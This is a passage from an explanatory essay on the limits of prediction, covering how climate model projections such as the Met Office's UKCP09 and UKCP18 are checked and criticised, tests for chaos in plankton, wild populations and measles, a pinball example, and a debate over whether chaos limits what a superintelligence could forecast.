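Projections of regional rainfall have also had mixed success. Models and observations both show that the heaviest rain has become more intense on average over the globe, but their agreement is less certain for individual regions. In the tropics, the contrast between wet and dry regions has grown, as models projected, but faster than in most of them. European rain is even harder to project because it depends on the position and strength of the jet stream. Models have also underestimated the drying and extreme heat of western Europe's summers,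 partly because these seem to involve changes in the winds.

Antarctic sea ice grew for the first 35 years of satellite measurements and has since fallen to record lows. Some researchers argued that this decline brings the observed trend into line with the models, but Roach and Polvani (2026) compared the area and concentration of the ice with many CMIP6 simulations and reached a different conclusion.

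### One history

It is hard to tell whether such a mismatch is the model's fault. Let O be the observed trend, M the forced trend in the model, F the true forced trend and c the part of the observed trend that is due to chance. Then

O − M = (F − M) + c

We know the left side, but not the model's error, F − M, or the contribution of chance, c. Averaging many runs of a model removes chance from M, but we can't do the same for O because we have only one Earth. Simpson and colleagues therefore advise comparing the observed trend with individual runs, not with their average. If the observed trend lies within the spread of the runs, chance could explain the mismatch. Otherwise, either the model's forced response or its internal variability is probably wrong.

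A longer record makes it easier to check a projection, because chance variations average out while an error in the forced response does not. In the calculation with yearly temperatures, doubling the record from 15 to 30 years cut the effect of chance by nearly two-thirds. But the Pacific and Atlantic have natural swings that last for decades, so the effect of chance shrinks more slowly there.

Simpson and colleagues list three other causes of a mismatch. The modellers may have put the wrong forcing into the model, for example by misjudging air pollution. The observations may be wrong. The comparison may be unfair. One earlier study reported that the coldest nights of the year were getting colder across the northern mid-latitudes, which no theory of warming predicted. Weather stations had closed disproportionately in the warmer, southern part of the region, which lowered the average. After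 researchers applied the same gaps to the models and allowed for them in the observations, the two agreed.

The number of comparisons also matters. If researchers checked 27 independent quantities in a perfect model, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they would have a 75 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Journals are also more likely to publish a discrepancy than a success. One run in 495 is too rare to dismiss easily on these grounds, but a regional trend that lies just outside the range of the models may well be due to chance.

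Agreement between models and observations can also mislead. In the previous generation of models, the runs that lost Arctic sea ice as fast as observed were those with too much global warming.

### Probabilities for a 25-kilometre square

Planners deciding how high to build a flood wall or how large to make a reservoir usually need local projections rather than the global average. In 2009 Britain's Met Office released UKCP09, a set of climate projections that gave probabilities for every 25-kilometre square of the country, in overlapping 30-year periods out to the 2080s. Users could look up the projected change in the wettest winter day or in average summer cloud. For central London, with medium emissions, the central estimate was a 20 to 30 per cent fall in summer rainfall.

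*An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections* (Frigg, Smith and Stainforth, 2015) describes how the Met Office produced these numbers. It began with a global model, HadCM3, whose cells were nearly 300 kilometres wide at mid-latitudes. Experts picked the 31 parameters they thought mattered most and gave a plausible range for each. To save computing time, the team made 280 runs with a simplified version whose ocean was 50 metres deep and had no currents, and 17 with the full model. Testing every combination of just two values per parameter would have taken 2³¹ runs, or more than two billion. The team therefore fitted an emulator, a statistical formula that estimates what the model would produce for settings it had not been run with.

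The next step gave more weight to settings that reproduced past climate well. In a simplified case, two versions of the model seem equally plausible beforehand. One projects 10 per cent less summer rain and the other 30 per cent less. If the first makes the observed past three times as probable as the second does, it gets a weight of 0.75 and the second gets 0.25. The weighted average projection is a fall of 15 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points.

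This accounts for uncertainty in the parameters but not for structural model error. To estimate that error, the team treated each of 12 other climate models in turn as the real world, found the settings at which their own model came closest to it, and recorded the remaining difference. They used the 12 differences to estimate how far their model might be from the real climate. If the differences average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the total standard deviation in the simplified case rises from 8.7 to √(8.7² + 10²), or 13.2. Finally, they used a regional model to turn the results into values for 25-kilometre squares.

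### The case against UKCP09, and the replies

Frigg and Smith had published the hawkmoth argument a year earlier, but most of their case with Stainforth does not depend on it. They object mainly to using other models as a stand-in for the real world. Subtracting one model from another removes any error they share, so the 12 differences cannot reveal errors common to all the models, such as the mountains that were too low and smooth in every model of the time. The Met Office team acknowledged this and called its estimate of structural error a lower bound. Frigg and colleagues reply that the whole distribution may be in the wrong place, as well as too narrow.

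They also doubt that the model was close enough to the real climate for this kind of correction to work. In an earlier test of 53 versions of the simplified model, the average error across 32 climate variables was five to eight times the standard deviation of the observations. A ratio that high means the real climate would have been extremely improbable if the model were right. The errors could still have been small in degrees or millimetres, because a variable that hardly fluctuates can produce a big ratio from a small error.

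Another objection is that the starting probabilities for the parameters were not neutral. The Met Office team treated all values in the middle of each expert's range as equally likely, but the probabilities this gives depend on how the parameter is expressed. Suppose ice falls through a cloud one kilometre deep at between 0.5 and 2 metres per second. If every speed is equally likely, the chance that it falls slower than 1 metre per second is one in three. If instead every fall time between 500 and 2,000 seconds is equally likely, the chance that it takes longer than 1,000 seconds, which is the same event, is two in three. The team tried two other sets of starting probabilities and found only modest changes in the results, but Frigg and colleagues say that both were too similar to the original to resolve the objection.

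Internal variability, the chance variation within the climate system, is a further problem. The project examined it with three runs of the full model. Over Birmingham, 30-year average rainfall increased by about 30 per cent in two runs and by just over 10 per cent in the third. According to the reports, the final probabilities include this uncertainty, but Frigg and colleagues could not find out how.

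Brian Hoskins, a meteorologist who led a review of UKCP09, wrote that no regional model or statistical procedure could compensate for errors in the global model, such as its poor simulation of blocking. Blocking occurs when a stationary area of high pressure diverts storms, and it causes many of Britain's droughts and cold spells. Simpson and colleagues list mismatches for the North Atlantic jet stream and high pressure over Greenland, which suggest that his concern still applies to newer models.

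The UKCP09 team argued in defence of its projections that a range of outcomes is of limited use to planners who do not know which outcomes are more likely. It said the models simulate many features of climate with skill and include all the major processes likely to matter this century. It also stated that its probabilities depended on the method, and that confidence was lower for local projections than for continental ones. One referee of the paper by Frigg and colleagues thought these caveats made the criticism unfair, because the team had never offered the numbers as a direct basis for decisions.

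This last defence is the least convincing, because the project's own worked examples used the probabilities to assess flood policy, overheating in buildings and future snow in Snowdonia. The other replies are stronger, since planners cannot wait for perfect models and will use some estimate of the future whether or not scientists supply one. Frigg and colleagues concede that they have not shown the projections to be wrong, only that the reasons for trusting them are inadequate. They also note that the project promised its product before anyone had published a method for producing it.

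### What UKCP18 changed

The Met Office released a successor, UKCP18, in November 2018. It still gave probabilities on a 25-kilometre grid, updated with newer models and observations and with uncertainty in the carbon cycle. The method was much the same, using an emulator and treating other models as stand-ins for the real world, so the objection about shared errors still applies.

The larger change was to add sets of simulations with no probabilities attached. One contains 28 global runs with cells of about 60 kilometres, 15 from versions of a newer Met Office model and 13 from other centres' models. Another has 12 runs for Europe with 12-kilometre cells, and in 2019 the Met Office added 12 runs for Britain with 2.2-kilometre cells. Users can follow a single run across days and places to see, for example, whether a dry spell in Wales coincides with one in Kent. Separate probabilities for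 each square do not show this.

The Met Office presents these runs as plausible futures, not as a sample for calculating odds, which is a more modest claim and easier to defend. The original 12 regional runs all came from versions of one global model that warms more than most, and all followed a very high emissions path. They add detail but little variety in model structure. The share of the 12 that show a drier summer is therefore not the probability that summers will be drier.

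### Four ways to describe one summer

A hypothetical water company near London has reservoirs that can cope with a fall of up to 30 per cent in average summer rain. A small extension would raise that limit to 40 per cent, and a new reservoir to 60 per cent. The example treats the projection as a bell curve centred on a 25 per cent fall, the middle of the UKCP09 range for London, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All the figures except the 25 per cent are invented. The table shows the chance that summer rain will decrease by more than each system can handle, and how that chance changes if the centre of the curve is wrong.

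| Centre of the curve | Present reservoirs | Small extension | New reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less rain | 9% | 2% | Less than 0.1% |
| 25% less rain | 37% | 16% | 1% |
| 40% less rain | 75% | 50% | 9% |

If the company trusts the middle row, it can weigh the cost of each option against the risk. But if the curve is in the wrong place, as Frigg and colleagues fear, the company will build too much or too little without knowing it.

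A storyline is a physically consistent account of how events could unfold, without a probability attached. The climate scientist Theodore Shepherd and colleagues set out the case for the method in 2018. In one storyline for the water company, the summer jet stream stays where it is and rainfall drops by 10 per cent. In another, the jet moves north, high pressure sits over southern England more often, and rainfall drops by 40 per cent. The company learns that its present system fails in the second case, that the small extension would only just cope, and that it needs to watch the jet stream. The main objection is that the method does not help the company decide how much to spend preparing for the second case. Someone also has to choose the storylines, and may leave out the one that happens. People also tend to overrate the likelihood of a vivid story.

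Another method is to give a range of changes that scientists cannot yet rule out. In 2007 Stainforth and colleagues proposed building this range from every model version that the evidence does not exclude. Suppose these versions project anything from 10 per cent more rain to 55 per cent less. Neither the present system nor the small extension is safe across that range, so the company might buy land for a new reservoir now but delay building it. The range does not show which changes are more likely, so it does not depend on starting probabilities. But it is only a minimum, because no one has tried every possible model, and a single odd model can widen it a great deal. Scientists must also decide how bad a model has to be before they exclude it. A very wide range may lead the company to choose the most expensive option, even if the worst case is extremely unlikely.

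IPCC authors judge the evidence and how well it agrees, then use fixed terms such as "medium confidence" or "likely", which means a probability of at least 66 per cent. This lets them allow for errors that the models share. In 2013 they rated the range that covered 90 per cent of the models' projections of global temperature as only "likely". For the water company, a statement might be that summer rain will likely fall by 10 to 40 per cent. The probability of an outcome outside that range is then up to 34 per cent, but the statement doesn't specify how much of that is on the dry side, so the chance that the small extension will fail could be anything from 0 to 34 per cent. The judgement also rests on experts who know the same models. Readers can misunderstand the terms too, as the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found when readers took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at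 least 90 per cent, to mean much less than that.

The company could use more than one of these. A range shows which options might fail, storylines show why, and a confidence statement shows how much support there is for the direction of change. None of them gives the precise odds that UKCP09 offered, so the company would have to choose an option that does tolerably well in many cases instead of the one with the best expected result.

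### What past success shows about a hotter world

The checks on global temperature cover a world that had warmed by little more than 1 °C by 2017. Projections for 2100 extend to 3 °C or more, and two models that agree about the past can differ greatly by then. In one hypothetical model, every degree of warming raises the planet's heat loss by 1.4 watts per square metre. In another, warming of T degrees raises it by 1.5T − 0.1T² watts per square metre, so each further degree adds less heat loss. At 1.3 °C of warming, the two differ by 0.04 watts per square metre, far too little to measure reliably. With a forcing of 5 watts per square metre, the first model eventually warms by 3.6 °C and the second by 5 °C.

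Comparing past projections with observations can still rule models out, and it can test a model's physics separately from the guesses about emissions. The 1971 projection that failed both of Hausfather and colleagues' tests came from a model with a very low climate sensitivity, which observations have since shown to be wrong. Models can also be tested on past climates unlike today's, as CESM2 was on the ice age, although the evidence from those climates is indirect and less precise than thermometer readings.

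Seasonal forecasts also test climate models, because some centres use nearly the same model for seasons and for centuries. Simpson and colleagues report that the errors in long-term trends that build up in forecasts of past seasons closely resemble those in CMIP6 models. Some errors in simulated clouds over the Southern Ocean appear within hours. Modellers can therefore find some faults without waiting decades, but not faults in slow processes that matter only after fifty years, such as changes in the deep ocean.

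Local probabilities for the 2080s are the hardest to check because the 2080s will happen only once. A weather service, by contrast, issues thousands of forecasts with a 30 per cent chance of rain, and they are reliable if it rains on about 30 per cent of those days. UKCP09 gave probabilities for hundreds of squares, but they are not hundreds of separate tests, because one shift in the jet stream would make most of the squares wetter or drier together. If summer rain in London turns out to have fallen by 25 per cent, the central estimate will have been right, but that single result would not prove wrong a forecaster who had given a fall of that size a 5 per cent chance.

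## Chaos in ecosystems, epidemics and games

Unlike weather forecasters, ecologists and epidemiologists often have only a list of counts, such as the plankton in a tank or the measles cases in a city. They have to work out from these counts whether the system is chaotic and how far ahead anyone could forecast it.

### Eight years of plankton

Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008), in *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, analysed an exceptionally long population record. The experiment began with 90 litres of Baltic Sea water and a layer of sediment in a plastic cylinder. Twice a week, researchers measured the bacteria, the algae and the small animals that ate them. The analysis covers 2,319 days, with 690 data points for each group of organisms. Although light and temperature were kept constant, the populations varied over several orders of magnitude and never settled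 down.

Irregular fluctuations can come from chaos or from random disturbances, and the two look alike on a graph. To tell them apart, researchers need to know the system's state, which a single count doesn't determine. A lake with 1,000 water fleas may be about to gain or lose fleas, depending on how much algae and how many fish it holds. If nobody has measured the algae and fish, researchers can represent the state by a short run of consecutive flea counts, because these reflect what the fleas ate and what ate them.

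The direct method of detecting chaos estimates the Lyapunov exponent by finding pairs of similar runs and measuring how quickly they diverge. But random shocks also drive similar runs apart, so noise looks like chaos under this method. The indirect method leaves the shocks out by fitting a rule that predicts the next count from earlier ones and calculating the exponent from that rule. However, a different rule can give a different exponent.

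Benincà and colleagues used both methods. The direct method gave an average exponent of 0.057 per day, with similar values for seven groups of organisms and two nutrients. The indirect method gave 0.04 per day for the whole food web, and at least 0.03 with 95 per cent confidence. They also trained a neural network to forecast each group. For most groups it explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance a few days ahead, but much less at 15 to 30 days, which is 5 to 15 plankton generations. It beat the best linear model, which is evidence that noise alone does not explain the fluctuations.

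This horizon is close to the two weeks often quoted for weather, but the cause is different. At a growth rate of 0.057 per day, a plankton forecast error takes 12 days to double, whereas errors in large weather patterns double in less than two days. Over 30 days the plankton error grows only 5.5-fold, so the forecasts must have started with large errors. By the horizon formula, counting the plankton ten times more accurately would add about 40 days, if the forecasting rule improved as much and chance events in the tank stayed small.

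In *Chaos theory discloses triggers and drivers of plankton dynamics in stable environment* (2019), Telesh, Schubert and colleagues object that the experiment had only one tank. They ran four tanks for a year under nearly identical conditions. The direct method gave positive exponents for almost every series, including a test series of random numbers, so they checked how well each exponent fitted the data and whether it differed from those of 100 randomly shuffled series. Five of the 20 organism series passed. When the researchers included the tanks' first weeks, those five no longer passed and others did.

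Telesh and colleagues conclude that chaos comes and goes in episodes, but it is at least as likely that about 100 counts per series are too few for a stable answer. Either way, their results show that a positive exponent from the direct method is weak evidence of chaos. The case for chaos in the longer experiment therefore rests mainly on the indirect method and the comparison with linear forecasts.

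### How long a record has to be

A newer test is designed to avoid mistaking slowly drifting noise for chaos. Such noise is easy to forecast one step ahead because the next value is usually close to the present one. Choi, Chanu and Park (2026), in *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise*, therefore had a neural network with memory use the values up to xₜ to predict a later change, xₜ₊₂ − xₜ₊₁. They class a series as chaotic if the squared correlation between predicted and true changes exceeds 0.5. Seven simulated chaotic systems scored close to 1, and six kinds of noise scored below about 0.1.

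Real data were harder. Choi and colleagues' chaotic group included six measured series, one of them disputed. All six passed with 2,000 or more data points, but only four passed with 200. Few ecological records come close to 2,000 points, which would take 2,000 years of annual counts.

The test also classed an index of the North Atlantic Oscillation as noise, as earlier studies had, although the atmosphere that produces the index is chaotic. When only the index is observed, the many parts of the atmosphere that affect it look like noise, as dropped variables do in a coarse model. Tests of this kind can therefore detect chaos that involves a few important variables, but a negative result does not rule out chaos.

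### Wild populations

According to Quanta Magazine (2022), theories of chaos in ecosystems had gone out of fashion by the mid-1990s, after surveys found little of it. One later survey classed only one of 634 series as chaotic. In *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022) suspected that the methods were at fault. They tested six methods on simulated populations, where they knew whether the dynamics were chaotic, and applied the best three to 172 records of wild populations, each with 30 to 197 counts.

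| Method | Chaos missed | False alarms | Wild series classed as chaotic | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect Lyapunov exponent | 29% | 4% | 34% | 45% |
| Recurrence (how often a series returns near earlier states) | 37% | 13% | 41% | 56% |
| Permutation entropy (how varied the order of high and low counts is) | 26% | 18% | 51% | 59% |
| Direct Lyapunov exponent | 8% | 66% | Not used | Not applicable |

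The last column corrects for the errors in the second and third. If a share p of the populations is chaotic, the indirect method should flag 0.71p + 0.04(1 − p) of all the populations. Setting this equal to 0.34 gives p = 0.45. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the methods make the same errors on wild populations as on simulated ones.

Earlier surveys mostly assumed that a population's next count depends only on its present one. When Rogers and colleagues made the same assumption in their indirect method, the share of chaotic series fell from 34 to about 10 per cent. Chaos was also harder to detect in short records. Among series with at least 70 counts, 58 per cent were chaotic, and when the researchers cut every chaotic series to 30 counts, 42 per cent were no longer classified as chaotic.

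Chaos was most common in plankton, at about 80 per cent of series, and least common in mammals, at 16 per cent. But 33 of the 34 plankton series came from one place, so they are not independent evidence. When each location counted once, 12 of 57 were chaotic, or 21 per cent. Among chaotic species, the exponent fell roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of body mass. A species a million times heavier than another would have an exponent about a tenth as large, and so a forecast horizon about ten times longer in days.

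Not everyone accepts that chaos is this common. *A minimal generalized Lotka-Volterra model links microbiome association diversity to proximity* (2026) argues that microbial communities are stable but close to the point where chaos begins. Behringer, McLaughlin and colleagues may have pushed a laboratory community past that point in *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations* (2025). They grew two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* together, one of which needed a nutrient that the other made. With fresh food every two days, the dependent strain settled at about 1 per cent of the population. With food every ten days, its share swung widely and irregularly. The experiment lasted 90 days, so ten-day feeding gave only about nine rounds, far too few to detect chaos from the counts. The evidence for chaos comes from a model fitted to the data, which has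 a positive Lyapunov exponent at the ten-day interval.

Where chaos occurs, some overall patterns may still be predictable. *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species* (Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte, 2024) describes a model community in which each species switches unpredictably between long periods of rarity and brief periods of abundance, while the proportion of rare and common species stays the same. Similarly, climate can be predictable when the weather on a particular day is not.

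### Measles

Measles leaves survivors immune, so an epidemic ends when too few people remain who can catch it, and births slowly supply more. Dalziel, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent Chaos of Measles Epidemics in the Prevaccination United States*, described this in steps of two weeks:

expected Iₜ₊₁ = βₜ Iₜ^0.975 Sₜ / Nₜ

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Bₜ − Iₜ₊₁

S is the number of people who can still catch measles, I the number infected, N the population and B the number of births. The transmission rate β changes with the seasons, mainly because children mix more during school terms.

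They fitted the model to 20 years of records from each of 80 cities. In all 40 cities in England and Wales, the exponent was negative, and epidemics mostly came every second year. In most of the 40 American cities it was positive, and a small difference in the starting number of susceptible people changed the later pattern of epidemics. A slightly longer summer period of low transmission in the American cities, perhaps due to longer school holidays, caused the difference. Similarly, changing the logistic map's parameter from 3.82 to 3.83 changes the kind of behaviour it produces.

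The exponents describe the fitted model, so they depend on its form. *Chaos and biological complexity in measles dynamics* reports that simple measles models can produce chaos, that adding age groups and more realistic seasons can remove it, and that adding random events can bring complex behaviour back.

A model can follow a non-chaotic epidemic for decades, as it did for measles in London. Becker, Wesolowski and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term dynamics of measles in London*, ran a similar model from a single starting state in 1897 for 4,877 weeks, or nearly 94 years, and it matched most of the changes in the epidemics' rhythm. But they had fitted the model to the same records and supplied it with the actual births and vaccinations. They also had to include a 38 per cent fall in contact between people during the 1918 influenza pandemic, without which the model missed a change in rhythm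 around 1920. A forecaster in 1897 could not have known any of this, so the run is closer to a climate projection than to a weather forecast.

People can also reduce contact because of a forecast, a problem weather forecasters do not have. Suppose each case of a disease infects two others, so that after five rounds of infection there are 32 times as many new cases per round. If publishing that figure frightens people into cutting contact by 38 per cent, each case infects 1.24 others and the increase is only about threefold. The forecast is then about 11 times too high, with no chaos involved and possibly because it was useful. Financial markets react even faster. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, points out that traders who discover a pattern in prices will probably profit from it until it disappears.

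Epidemiologists know roughly what equations to write, which ecologists often do not. A neural network can learn a rule from data instead, but the equations are still useful. The review *Bridging Traditional Modeling and Artificial Intelligence in Measles Epidemiology* highlights a 2024 comparison in which combining equations with a neural network gave better measles forecasts than either alone.

### Twelve bounces

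Pinball is severely chaotic, even though its rules are simple and known and the ball does not react to forecasts. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps L between them are 5 centimetres wide.

A second ball travels on a parallel path, a tiny distance d to one side. Because the disk is curved, this ball strikes a surface tilted by an extra angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles that angle, so the two paths now diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R. After crossing the gap, the balls are at least 2Ld/R apart. With these sizes, each bounce multiplies the distance between them by at least 5.

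An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 0.04 millimetres after eight bounces, 1 millimetre after ten and 2.4 centimetres after twelve. The last distance is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it. Someone who can aim to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball on the fourth bounce. Aiming a million times more precisely extends this by only eight or nine bounces.

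Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow an 80-gram pinball to be aimed with an error about ten million times smaller than an atom's width, which is enough for roughly 22 bounces. Heninger's claim that quantum mechanics forbids aiming more finely than an atom's width is therefore wrong for something as heavy as a pinball, but his argument only requires the number of bounces to be finite.

### Does chaos limit intelligence?

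Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* to question the assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform people at almost everything. By superintelligence they mean something with unlimited thinking power that must still obey the laws of physics. They argue that extra intelligence soon stops improving forecasts of a chaotic system. This limit differs from computational irreducibility because it comes from missing information about the present, which no amount of thought can supply. They suggest that some human behaviour is unpredictable for the same reason, which might make people harder to manipulate. But they accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people can.

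Critics accept the arithmetic of Heninger's pinball example but reject his conclusion that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan to do consistently well. Heninger himself notes that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, then send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. Critics argue that such players can keep scoring until they tire, so the limit on predicting bounces does not limit the score.

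A player who could nudge the ball would not need to avoid the disks either. Suppose a fast machine measures the ball after every bounce and nudges it back to within 0.1 millimetres of its intended path. The error grows to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the machine corrects it again. Because the machine has to predict only one bounce ahead, it can keep the ball on the path for a thousand bounces, although nobody could predict the ball's motion for more than a few without the nudges.

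Many plans do not depend on the unpredictable details. Nobody could have predicted years in advance when measles would peak in an American city with chaotic outbreaks, but a vaccination campaign does not need that date. Critics add that chaos limits people too, and people have still built cities and reached the Moon. An argument that would have ruled out those achievements cannot be used to determine how much more a better planner could do.

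The critics are right about skill, but some of them overstate how easy chaotic systems are to steer. A tiny push has large effects, but steering with such pushes requires measuring the system finely and pushing it often. According to AI Impacts, corrections must act on the same quantities that the chaos amplifies and arrive before the error has grown large. A machine can do this for one steel ball. In the atmosphere, errors in small eddies grow within minutes, and nobody can observe or push all of them. A single push today would change the weather in three weeks, but nobody could predict how.

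Heninger and Johnson's claim about limits on detailed prediction therefore holds for any intelligence and any truly chaotic system. Their suggestion about human behaviour is much less certain. AI Impacts reports good evidence of chaos in single neurons and small networks of them, but researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal activity in the whole brain show chaos or noise. It is also unknown whether the brain amplifies atomic-scale randomness into different decisions. Even if it does, manipulation may not require much prediction. Swindlers succeed without knowing what a victim will think next, because they can watch the victim's reactions and adjust.
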